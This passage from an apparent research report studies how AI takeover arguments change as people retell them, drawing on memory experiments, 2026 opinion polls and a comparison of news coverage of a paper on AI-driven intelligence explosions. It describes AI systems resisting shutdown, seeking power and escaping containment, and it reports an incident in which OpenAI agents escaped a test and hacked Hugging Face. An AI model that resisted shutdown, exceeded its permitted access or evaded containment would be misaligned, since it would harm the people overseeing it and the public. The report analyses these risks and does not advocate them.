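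Conversation can also make a story more conventional. In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, 20 people worked in pairs to recall "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes and again after a week. They changed it in much the same ways as people who worked alone in earlier research. Recordings show that they did this by questioning and deferring to each other, and by working out what must have happened from what would make sense. Two people trying to remember why an AI system would resist its makers might reason in this way and agree that someone must have programmed it to.

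### When strange ideas are easier to remember

Other experiments have found that people remember some unfamiliar ideas better than familiar ones. Barrett and Nyhof (2001), in *Spreading nonnatural concepts*, tested a theory about why religions and folk tales contain so many impossible beings. According to the theory, people remember an idea well if it breaks one of their basic expectations about a category but otherwise fits it. One example is a tree that overhears conversations, since people expect trees not to hear. A bright purple tree is merely unusual, because a tree could be a strange colour without breaking any basic expectation about trees.

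In Barrett and Nyhof's retelling chains, participants passed on items that broke a basic expectation more successfully than ordinary or merely bizarre ones. In a version with spoken stories, this advantage remained three months later.

The advantage holds only when there are not too many such ideas. In *Memory and Mystery*, Norenzayan and colleagues (2006) compared people's memory for different mixtures of ordinary and impossible ideas. After a week, a mostly ordinary mixture with a few impossible ideas had an advantage over mixtures that were entirely ordinary or mostly impossible. Among the folk tales collected by the Brothers Grimm, they found that the successful ones were especially likely to be mostly ordinary with a few impossible ideas.

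This may explain why a story full of ghosts was so poorly preserved in Bartlett's chains, even though ghosts are a classic example of a memorable impossible being. In "The War of the Ghosts", a man has a wound but feels no pain, and the story does not explain how this relates to the ghosts. British readers had to remember several strange events without knowing how they were connected.

Parts of the takeover argument may be strange in a way that helps them survive retelling. Most people assume that machines don't want anything, so "the program wants to stay switched on" breaks one basic expectation and is easy to repeat. It could survive retelling better than "AI will take jobs", which breaks none.

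The reasoning behind that sentence has no such advantage. Step one, about how training shapes goals, and step two, about how goals connect to means, are both abstract, and a listener can find them hard to follow without finding them strange. A good memory for impossible beings would therefore help people remember a machine with desires but not why it has them, which would leave them with the film version of the argument.

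How much this helps also depends on the audience. Someone who has seen several films about machines coming to life already has an idea of them, so the claim would do well because it is familiar. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may no longer be surprised when a program says it wants something. Barrett and Nyhof's theory would predict the greatest advantage among people who still think of AI as an ordinary tool.

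A written version of the argument could apply Norenzayan and colleagues' finding by including one strange claim among ordinary facts about companies, tests and deadlines. A message that also described self-improving systems, deception and human extinction would contain several unfamiliar ideas, which would make each one harder to remember. This is speculation, since their experiment used lists and folk tales, and the parts of an argument depend on each other more than the items in a list do.

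The advantage is consistent with the theory of priors. Like the biased speech discussed earlier, it raises a claim's long-run share without removing the influence of the prior. A memorable claim can still lose to a familiar one if listeners doubt that the speaker meant it.

### Measuring alarm and content together

The experiments on alarm mostly measure tone, while those in this section measure content, so neither group directly shows what happens when a frightening, unfamiliar claim competes with a milder, familiar one. The triclosan study measured both tone and content, but Moussaïd and colleagues did not classify its units of information by familiarity.

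A 2026 experiment, *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, also recorded both. People passed on percentages for the traits of two groups, their own and another, along 18 chains of ten. The traits were positive, negative or neutral. The researchers chose starting percentages that averaged 50% for each type of trait, and varied which trait got which number so that every combination was equally common. Any later difference between positive and negative traits therefore could not have come from the starting percentages.

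The researchers could keep the starting point this even because the message consisted of numbers. An argument is harder to balance, but Acerbi's method of changing one detail would help. In one of his stories, that detail was the likely source of a hospital outbreak. A story about a serious failure at a power company could likewise have one version in which an AI system acted on its own goals and another in which criminals misused it. The damage would be the same in both, so any difference in how well people passed on the cause would have to come from the cause itself.

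Experimenters could also separate alarm from familiarity by writing both a warning and a reassurance about each risk. The first person would read one of each about a takeover, job losses and scams. If people mainly keep bad news, all three warnings should outlast the reassurances. If they mainly keep what they expected to hear, both statements about jobs should survive and both about a takeover should disappear. If both effects are at work, the warning about jobs should last longest and the reassurance about a takeover should disappear first.

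## Surveys of what different audiences already expect from AI

Both theories depend on what an audience expected before hearing the message. For AI, the closest available evidence is opinion polling, most of it American. Polls measure these expectations only roughly, because pollsters ask people what they fear themselves, not what they think a worried speaker means. Someone who fears an AI takeover may still assume that everyone else is talking about jobs.

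### How negative the public already is

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and had reached 52% by 2023.

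Other pollsters get different figures, partly because they offer different answer choices. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and noted that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. The triclosan experiment's measure of alarm leaves out neutral sentences, so the closest equivalent in a poll is the negative share among people who took a side. The table gives this share for Pew and four other surveys from 2026: Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

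| Survey | Middle answer offered? | Negative | Positive | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | Yes | 52% | 9% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | Yes | 39% | 9% | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Yes | 39% | 18% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | No | 53% | 34% | 61% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | No | 57% | 42% | 58% |

If these shares resemble what people expect to hear, a balanced article about AI should become more alarming as Americans retell it, and an entirely negative one should become less so. The six-statement takeover argument in the earlier example was 67% negative, which is within the range of 58% to 85%, so it is unclear from the theory of priors whether retelling would make it more or less alarming.

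The effect of retelling could differ for younger people. Among adults under 30, the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 19% to 11%. Among those who chose one or the other, the concerned share rose from 67% to 83%. A chain of young adults retelling the same argument might therefore end with a more alarming message now than it would have in 2024.

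A single answer is also a noisy measure of one person's expectations. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and asked both times whether AI's effect on the United States would be positive or negative. The two answers correlated at 0.64, which means that many people had either changed their minds or never held a firm view.

### What people choose from a list

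Most Americans expect AI to lead to job losses. McClain and Park found that 71% expect this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expect it over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In the March edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), about seven in ten expected it.

Anthropic (2026) gives the most detailed list of worries, though the company develops the Claude models and so has a commercial interest in how people see AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025. Respondents saw 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, becoming unable to think without AI worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common worries. A rogue AI that destroys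 civilisation came last, at 27%, as reported from Anthropic's chart in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

Anthropic points out that the most common fears about AI all have a precedent in an older technology. Factory machines took jobs, smartphones made people dependent and social media spread falsehoods. People who have lived through these changes can fill in the missing parts of a story about AI and jobs, but the claim about an AI takeover has no such precedent outside fiction.

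YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, and Roser left out polls based on panels that anyone can join. In an extreme example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in one such poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but 3% agreed when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless or joking answers distort the figure for a rare belief much more than for a common one. The 27% for rogue AI could therefore be too high, while the 64% for job loss is probably close, since Pew and Gallup got similar results with random samples.

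### What people mention without a list

A survey that lists possible worries can remind people of ones they would not have thought of themselves. People retelling an argument they half remember have no such list, so answers to open-ended questions are a better guide to how they would fill the gaps.

The largest collection of such answers is in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, from December 2025. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers, and one person's answer could fall into several categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Misuse by criminals and other bad actors came up in 13.0% of interviews. Existential risk, which included uncontrollable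 or misaligned AI as well as extinction, came up in 6.7%, the lowest of the 13 main categories.

Four worries appear in both of Anthropic's studies in roughly the same form:

| Worry | Chosen from a list (US public) | Mentioned unaided (Claude users) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | 22.3% | 2.9 |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56% | 16.3% | 3.4 |
| Misinformation | 52% | 13.6% | 3.8 |
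| Rogue AI or existential risk | 27% | 6.7% | 4.0 |

The list raised every figure by a fairly similar ratio, though it raised the rarest worry most. Some of the gap must also come from differences between the respondents, since the interviewees had all chosen to use Claude, and heavy AI users worried less about every harm in the American survey. The interviewees were also describing their fears to Claude, whose maker might cause the harms they feared. The two studies therefore support a modest version of the idea that lists inflate rare worries.

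The interviewees raised 2.3 concerns each on average, so existential risk made up only about 3% of all the concerns they mentioned. That prior is lower than the 10% in the two-claim example, but it treats every other concern as an alternative to the takeover claim. A listener who has caught part of the message will have ruled some of them out.

In its September poll, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. People were the greater concern for 52% and agents for 33%, so agents' share among those who picked one of the two was 39%. The interviews give a similar figure, with existential risk making up about 34% of the mentions of either existential risk or malicious use.

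The two-claim model from the convergence theory shows how much this matters. The table assumes 90% fidelity, listeners who sample from their posterior, and a first speaker who means to describe a takeover.

| Prior for the takeover claim | After 1 listener | After 3 | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (all worries are rivals) | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| 10% (the earlier example) | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| 39% (misuse is the only rival) | 77% | 54% | 39% |

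When a speaker makes clear that the danger is a disaster that threatens human survival, listeners can rule out job losses and unreliable answers. They only have to decide whether the AI itself or a malicious person using it would cause the disaster. Saying only that AI "worries a lot of experts" leaves all of these interpretations open.

### The worries that sound most like a takeover

Job loss may be the most common worry about AI, but other worries are easier to mistake for fear of an AI takeover. Anthropic's category for lost autonomy covers both AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive. In the October poll for ABC News, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of human extinction.

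"We could lose control" could refer to an existential risk or to people letting chatbots think for them. Suppose a listener hears only that phrase, and it fits both worries equally well and no others. With the shares from the interviews as priors, the probability that the speaker meant an existential risk is 6.7 / (6.7 + 21.9), or 23%. The listener would more often conclude that the speaker meant people letting chatbots think for them, and would then pass on an argument about bad habits that still used the word "control".

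Step two of the takeover argument, in which a system seeks power because power helps with almost any goal, also resembles something many Americans already believe about AI companies. In May, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies and developers were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of those who answered, 78% thought the companies wanted more power for themselves, 78% thought they wanted to replace human workers, and 71% thought they wanted to advance science and medicine. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A listener who half remembers that "AI wants power" could easily take it to mean that the people who own AI want power, rather than that the system has goals of its own.

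That replacement would matter because it changes the remedy. Someone worried about powerful companies might be satisfied with different owners or stricter competition rules, but neither would help if nobody could control the AI systems.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Two of the September polls followed months of news about AI agents acting outside their instructions. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, mentions that OpenAI's agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. An Anthropic researcher then resigned over the danger of extinction, and heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. These events should have made the takeover claim familiar, if any events could.

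The polls on extinction can't show whether they did, because the pollsters asked different questions before and after:

| Date (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–June | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Mid-September | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
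| October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The first row is from Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The second is from a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The other two are from Quinnipiac and ABC News. Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans take extinction seriously, depending on whether "somewhat concerned" and "moderate risk" count. The share giving the strongest answer varies less, from 27% to 38%, and the October figure is only six points above the one from early June.

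Pollsters repeated some broader questions. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 53% did in September. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was 36% in August and 39% in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and the August poll perhaps a similar number, so the three-point difference could easily be chance. General worry about AI therefore seems to have changed little, and even after the news about rogue agents, more people feared human misuse than rogue AI.

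However, 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. They may now be quicker to guess that a friend who is worried about AI has a takeover in mind, whatever they think of that claim. If so, the news would act like the outside evidence in the convergence theory, and a long chain of retellings would settle at a higher share of takeover claims.

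Before the summer, at least, people who thought extinction was likely seldom treated AI as a top political issue. Only 6% of Jain's respondents named it among their top two, and 25 of every 27 who expected extinction left it out. In a separate poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year.

People therefore recognise the takeover claim when a pollster presents it, but few bring it up themselves. In a chain of retellings, a listener at first only has to recognise what a clear speaker means, which most people could probably do. To pass the claim on later, the same person has to remember it without help and think it worth mentioning. The greatest loss may come in the days between hearing an argument and repeating it, a delay that most laboratory chains leave out.

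### What one message does to its reader

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that takeover arguments draw attention away from present problems such as biased systems. In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then measured how concerned people were about different risks.

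Headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants remained much more concerned about the immediate harms. This is evidence against one way a takeover claim could crowd out a familiar worry in a reader's mind, or the reverse.

The result does not rule out replacement further along the chain, because participants rated risks that the researchers had named and never had to recall the headline. Someone with two fears and little time to talk will probably mention the one that is easier to explain. Wilson's pilot did not ask participants to retell anything either. To measure what the next person would hear, an experimenter could wait a day and ask participants to write down what they would tell a friend.

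Most Americans may not read AI risk arguments in their original form. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people's main sources of information on AI include social media, traditional news and science communicators. Many people who hear the argument that AI could take over therefore hear it from someone who has already shortened it.

### Audiences outside the United States

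Anthropic's interviews are the broadest source on other countries, though they include only Claude users. About 18% of interviewees in Sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in both Central and South Asia had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America and 9% in Western Europe. Economic worries came up in 24.6% of North American interviews and 15.9% of Central Asian ones. Anthropic suggests that job losses may seem remote in places where AI has not yet changed daily work.

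If that is right, the familiar worry that replaces a takeover claim should differ between countries, and some audiences may have no strong worry about AI. Among those audiences, the claim could last longer, turn into a worry about something other than AI, or fail to interest anyone.

Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries. According to 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* (a Russian summary of the results), 50.8% in Britain, 50.2% in Canada, 48.3% in France, 47.7% in the United States and 45.1% in Germany saw risks in uncontrolled AI development. The American figure matches the 48% who wanted a pause in development according to Blaze Media, so all five figures probably measure support for a pause. They suggest that Americans are about as cautious as people in the other wealthy countries listed, but they don't show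 which dangers people have in mind.

### People who use AI heavily

The Annenberg researchers grouped respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Of those who had not used it, 54% expected its effect on the United States to be negative and 9% positive. Of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a negative effect and 29% a positive one. Among respondents who expected either a positive or a negative effect, therefore, 86% of non-users and 50% of heavy users expected a negative one.

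Nearly equal shares of non-users (58%), light users (59%) and heavy users (57%) expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. Anthropic found a larger difference in worry about job loss, which was reported by 70% of people who don't use AI and 54% of those who use it at work every day. Heavy users may expect the same losses as everyone else but feel less threatened by them.

People may use AI because they were already enthusiastic about it, rather than becoming enthusiastic by using it. Anthropic's heaviest users, about 6% of Americans, tend to be young, male and early to adopt new technology. Using AI does not remove worry either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users describe themselves as worried, compared with half of all Americans.

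A takeover argument retold among heavy users should therefore become calmer than one retold among people who avoid AI. Its subject would probably also shift from takeover to unreliability, which was the most common concern in Anthropic's interviews. In a related count, 29% of interviewees had seen it for themselves. Someone who corrects a chatbot's mistakes every day could easily take "the tests don't catch the problem" to mean that the product still makes things up. The retold argument would then be close to the invented ending in which AI gets things wrong but is mostly useful.

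### AI researchers and the alignment community

Even AI researchers may not keep the argument intact, because many don't know its parts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind step two. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

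The experts Field surveyed fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not. The first group would most naturally read "the system resists shutdown" as a report of a software fault. AI researchers retelling a risk argument in a chain might therefore keep the conclusion, which most of them have heard, but disagree about the mechanism, which some might leave out. The sample was small, and people who already had strong opinions may have been more willing to take part.

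In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger sample of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey predates most of the recent evidence that models can recognise tests, so its figures are dated. They still suggest that many researchers take the claim seriously without expecting it to come true, and would have reason to repeat the "may" in step four.

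The alignment community consists of people who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. The community's prior on what a speaker means is separate from such estimates and must be much higher. When one alignment researcher tells another that she is worried about AI, loss of control is the obvious reading. Assuming a prior of 80% and the same 90% fidelity, the takeover claim in the two-claim model survives in 91% of chains after one listener and 83% after three.

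These specialists also know the four steps well enough to correct a bad account of them, so their fidelity is probably higher than 90%. But they could fill in steps that an outsider left out, and leave the conversation sure that his argument was better than it was.

### Policymakers

Elected officials are the hardest audience to assess because nobody has polled them the way pollsters poll the public. Their public statements differ. Donald Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is on the left, has proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, has also called for federal action. The simple convergence proof would not apply to a group this divided, and the members with the firmest views could have disproportionate influence.

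Voters' priorities may also affect which version of the argument officials find useful. Respondents to Anthropic's survey most wanted the government to act on privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). An aide with one paragraph for an AI takeover argument might attach it to one of these issues, or to competition with China, because the office already has a position on them. The argument would then change for reasons unrelated to memory.

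### Predictions by audience

The table gives predictions based on the survey evidence and the two theories. No experiment has tested any row. The predictions assume that members of one audience retell the four-step argument to each other, starting with the version that is 67% negative. The priors are about what a listener expects a worried speaker to mean.

| Audience | Prior on takeover | General worry | Predicted change in alarm | Predicted change in content |
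|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Low when the speaker is vague, perhaps 40% when survival is clearly at stake | High | Level or up | Mostly becomes jobs, dependence or misuse within about three retellings |
| Heavy AI users | Low, perhaps 3–10% | Moderate, evenly split | Slightly down, unless bias toward bad news cancels the fall | Becomes unreliable products, jobs or dependence |
| AI researchers | Moderate, with two camps | Moderate | Slightly down, as doubts about step four survive | Conclusion mostly survives, step two often disappears |
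| Alignment community | High, perhaps 80% | High about takeover | Little change | All four steps mostly survive |
| Policymakers | Unknown and probably very mixed | Unknown | Uncertain | Becomes a question of regulation, liability or competition |

The prediction about the content of the public's retellings is the best supported, because people rank AI takeover below more familiar worries in prompted polls, forced choices and open interviews. The prediction about how alarming those retellings will be is weaker, because it depends on a bias toward bad news that has appeared in retelling chains about other subjects, and on a polling figure that changes by 27 points with the wording of the question. The row for researchers is based mostly on one survey of 111 people, and the row for policymakers is little more than a guess.

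A change in news coverage could quickly make the first row out of date. In the two-claim model, raising listeners' prior for the takeover claim from 10% to 39% would raise the share of chains that still contain the claim after three listeners from 15% to 54%. To detect such a change, pollsters could ask a question that costs no more than the ones they already use: "A friend tells you she is worried about AI. What do you think she is worried about?"

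## Published retellings of AI risk claims compared with their originals

Unlike polls, which measure what audiences expect, news reports can show what people do with an actual argument, because anyone can compare a report with its original. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) drew reports in at least nine languages. The 22 researchers who published it on 28 September 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

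### The original paper

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It would begin when AI systems did enough AI research to produce better systems, which would then do more of the research. Once such systems matched expert researchers, one company's existing computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

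The paper also gives four reasons this might not happen. New ideas get harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers there are.

The most quotable claim is that a year's worth of progress at today's pace could take about five weeks. It depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and if *r* is below 1, progress fades. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would make progress ten times faster after about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. But the uncertainty ranges, given in an endnote, extend below 1 for two of the three areas.

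Chan and colleagues then describe three risks. Dangers such as cyberattacks, engineered viruses and disruption to jobs could arrive faster than society can adapt. People could lose control of AI systems. A state or company with a small lead could turn that lead into overwhelming power.

The takeover claim is the second of these and takes up one paragraph. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems, and "misaligned" systems could tamper with their successors or escape containment, leading to outcomes that could include, "at the extreme, the marginalization or extinction of humanity". This mostly covers step three of the four-step argument, the failure of checks. The paragraph does not explain how training produces goals that nobody chose (step one) or why almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power (step two), so a reporter could repeat the paper faithfully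 and still leave readers wondering why an AI system would want to escape.

### Four reports from the first day

Four reports appeared within a day of the paper. Olson (2026) wrote *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* for the American site Axios, and Stan (2026) wrote *The window for action may close* for The Next Web. Brazil's Exame published *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), and 정 (2026) wrote *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* for the Korean site iNews24.

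| Text | Headline | Risk named | Hedges | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A question | Too little time to adapt, loss of control, concentrated power; extinction "at the extreme" | Four obstacles, mixed evidence, uncertain effects | Mid-2028 for automating months-long research projects, from "tentative" extrapolations |
| Olson | Pioneers warn of an explosion | Too little time for governments to respond | "Far from certain", all four obstacles | None |
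| Stan | A closing window for action | All three; extinction "at the extreme" | "Could", "tentative" | Mid-2028 |
| Exame | Pace could become uncontrollable | Too little time to adapt, loss of control; extinction at the extreme | Two of the four obstacles, great uncertainty | Mid-2028 |
| 정 | A threat to humanity | Loss of control; extinction in the worst case | "Could", "worst case" | Within two years |

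Olson's Axios report kept every obstacle but left out extinction and takeover. 정's Korean report left out the obstacles and put extinction in its first paragraph. In the paper by Chan and colleagues, extinction comes at the end of a long chain of conditions, in the discussion of one of three risks. Anyone who retells the Korean report will start from a more alarming message than the paper's, and anyone who retells the Axios report will start from a calmer one.

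정 also dropped "marginalization" and kept "extinction". A takeover in which people survive but no longer decide anything is harder to picture than everyone dying. The first invented ending at the start of this report made the same change, replacing loss of control with death.

The Korean report's "within two years" is about right for mid-2028, but the report presents the date as what the researchers themselves expect. Chan and colleagues attributed it to "some tentative extrapolations", which assumed that the length of task AI systems can complete will keep doubling roughly every three months.

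Axios's report fits the theory of priors most closely. Olson did not list loss of control among the paper's risks, and mentioned control only in connection with Axios's own reporting on incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The concrete dangers come near the end, in a paragraph about Hinton, who has discussed job losses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. All three also appear in the paper, but a reader who remembers a famous name and the most concrete details would tell a friend that Hinton is worried about jobs and hackers.

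Olson also wrote that AI models able to improve themselves "will create" an explosion, and several paragraphs later reported that one is "far from certain", so a hurried reader could come away believing either claim.

The reports sometimes leave out familiar claims, though. Of the four, only Stan kept the risk of concentrated power, although most Americans already believe that AI companies want more power for themselves.

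Exame gives the warning about extinction in full in its main text, but in the short answers that recap the article at the end, it writes only that a loss of control could have "serious consequences for humanity". It also drops the doubt from a reassuring point. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, while Exame writes that data and computing power are lacking, which makes the explosion sound less likely. Another report instead removed doubt about the danger.

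### What is out of control

In thirteen published reports of the paper, including these four, no headline mentions jobs or the possibility of AI systems escaping human control. Only the Korean headline mentions a threat to humanity.

Three headlines use "uncontrolled" or "uncontrollable" to describe AI progress going too fast, rather than the AI systems. Exame refers to the pace of AI's evolution becoming uncontrollable. ABC Color's *22 gurús de la IA piden normas* (2026), from Paraguay, and enikos.gr's *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, from Greece, both refer to an uncontrolled explosion. In the paper, people lose control of AI systems that then act against them.

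The headline keeps the word "control" but changes the claim. A pace that nobody controls describes any technology that gets ahead of the law, and it doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. Chan and colleagues invite this reading, since slowing an explosion down is one of their main recommendations. A reader who saw only the headline would have little reason to think of a takeover.

Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, from Israel, went further in its list of risks, claiming that as people do less of the research, it becomes harder to understand how systems make decisions and what they can really do. People have the same worry about transparency with credit scores and hospital software. Srugim also added a benefit, AI helping against climate change, whereas the paper's own examples are medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing.

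The reports most often repeated the paper's last sentence, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Eight of the thirteen quote or closely paraphrase it, in English, Portuguese, Russian, Romanian, Greek and Hebrew, and all eight keep the "may". Reports were far more likely to keep this hedge, which is part of a short, quotable sentence, than the four obstacles in a separate section. The sentence conveys urgency but doesn't include the takeover claim.

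### Reports based on other reports

Most of these reporters could have read the paper. Some evidently worked from another report, which makes a short chain.

Four sites relied on the same article in The Guardian: enikos.gr, MK.ru (*Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»*, 2026), HotNews.ro (*„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*) and Digi24 (*„Nașii” AI avertizează asupra unei „explozii a inteligenței”*). All four quote the paper's sentence warning about human control. The two Romanian articles are nearly the same, but their headlines differ in tone. HotNews.ro's refers to a dangerous explosion, and Digi24's refers to what could be the most important technological development.

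According to the paper, AI systems write over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic. These four reports all wrongly say Anthropic claims that AI now produces 80% of "its own" code. The phrase probably came from The Guardian, where "its" could have meant the company's, but in translation it reads as if AI were writing itself. That is more startling than the original and closer to what people have learned from films to expect of AI, so both theories would predict the change.

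MK.ru's version of the paper's last sentence replaces "intelligence explosion" with "information explosion", a much more familiar phrase for having too much to read. This looks like a translator's slip, since the article uses the correct term elsewhere and contains other garbled phrases. The substitution resembles the change from "canoe" to "boat" in Bartlett's experiments, except that it also loses the original meaning.

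MK.ru's third-hand report repeated one of the paper's reasons for doubting the effects of an explosion, that new technologies would have to wait for supply chains. Olson, Exame and 정 included none of the paper's specific doubts about the effects, even though they wrote about the paper directly.

*Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site InfoCom, draws on two good summaries of the paper. It gives figures and reasons in almost the same order as *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short online summary that the research organisation GovAI published alongside the paper, and it cites Axios for the obstacles. The writer was careful and lost little, keeping all three risks and most of the doubts.

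Other reports turned a possibility into a fact. Chan and colleagues ask whether AI could compress years of progress into months. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that advances that used to take years now arrive in months. Chan and colleagues write that AI produces "most" of the code, while ABC Color reports that humans no longer write it. The first invented ending also changed "may" to "already", and ABC Color made that change in one step.

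Numbers can also grow in retelling. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Chan and colleagues mention roughly 1,200 agents and then describe what "these agents" did, including the hacking, without giving the smaller number. In the summary above 董's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, more than a thousand agents have engaged in unauthorised hacking. Nobody needed to exaggerate on purpose, because it is natural to conclude from Chan and colleagues' wording that all 1,200 agents took part.

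The same summary ends with a warning that humanity "will" face a systemic loss of control unless regulators act at once. The headline leads with the five-week figure.

*Un informe analiza los riesgos*, a report in the Spanish-language computing publication Diario TI, is at the other extreme. It describes the evidence as preliminary, mixed and partly indirect, and points out that Anthropic has not built a system that can develop its own successor. It replaces "loss of control" with "control failures", which it lists alongside cyberattacks and job disruption, and adds that the paper's recommendations are not evidence of an imminent loss of human control. This is close to the predictions for heavy AI users, that the message becomes calmer and takeover looks more like a fault. But one report for IT professionals is weak evidence, and its author may simply have read the paper carefully.

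### A warning that was mainly about takeover

In Chan and colleagues' paper, takeover is one risk among several. Hinton made it his main point as he prepared to address European leaders at an informal summit in Dublin. He was passing on part of a message from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. Christiano had said in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years and a significant risk within six to twelve months.

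Hinton's account is a rare published example of a listener changing his mind and passing the message on. He had been telling audiences that the danger might arrive within ten years. After hearing Christiano, he said it might arrive in 18 months and that he would tell government leaders so.

Two sites then picked up the warning from British newspapers. The headline of *„Nașul AI” îi avertizează pe liderii UE*, published by Romania's Antena 3, says AI "could" take control of the world and kill people in three years, but the opening sentence says it "will" unless someone stops it. That sentence also credits the warning to Hinton, the most famous person in the story, although the article's three-year estimate comes from Christiano, a specialist who forecast a high risk.

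Hinton said that if a system becomes superintelligent, you won't control it and it will control you. In Bulgaria, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* kept "may" in its opening sentence, but its headline says this will happen "soon".

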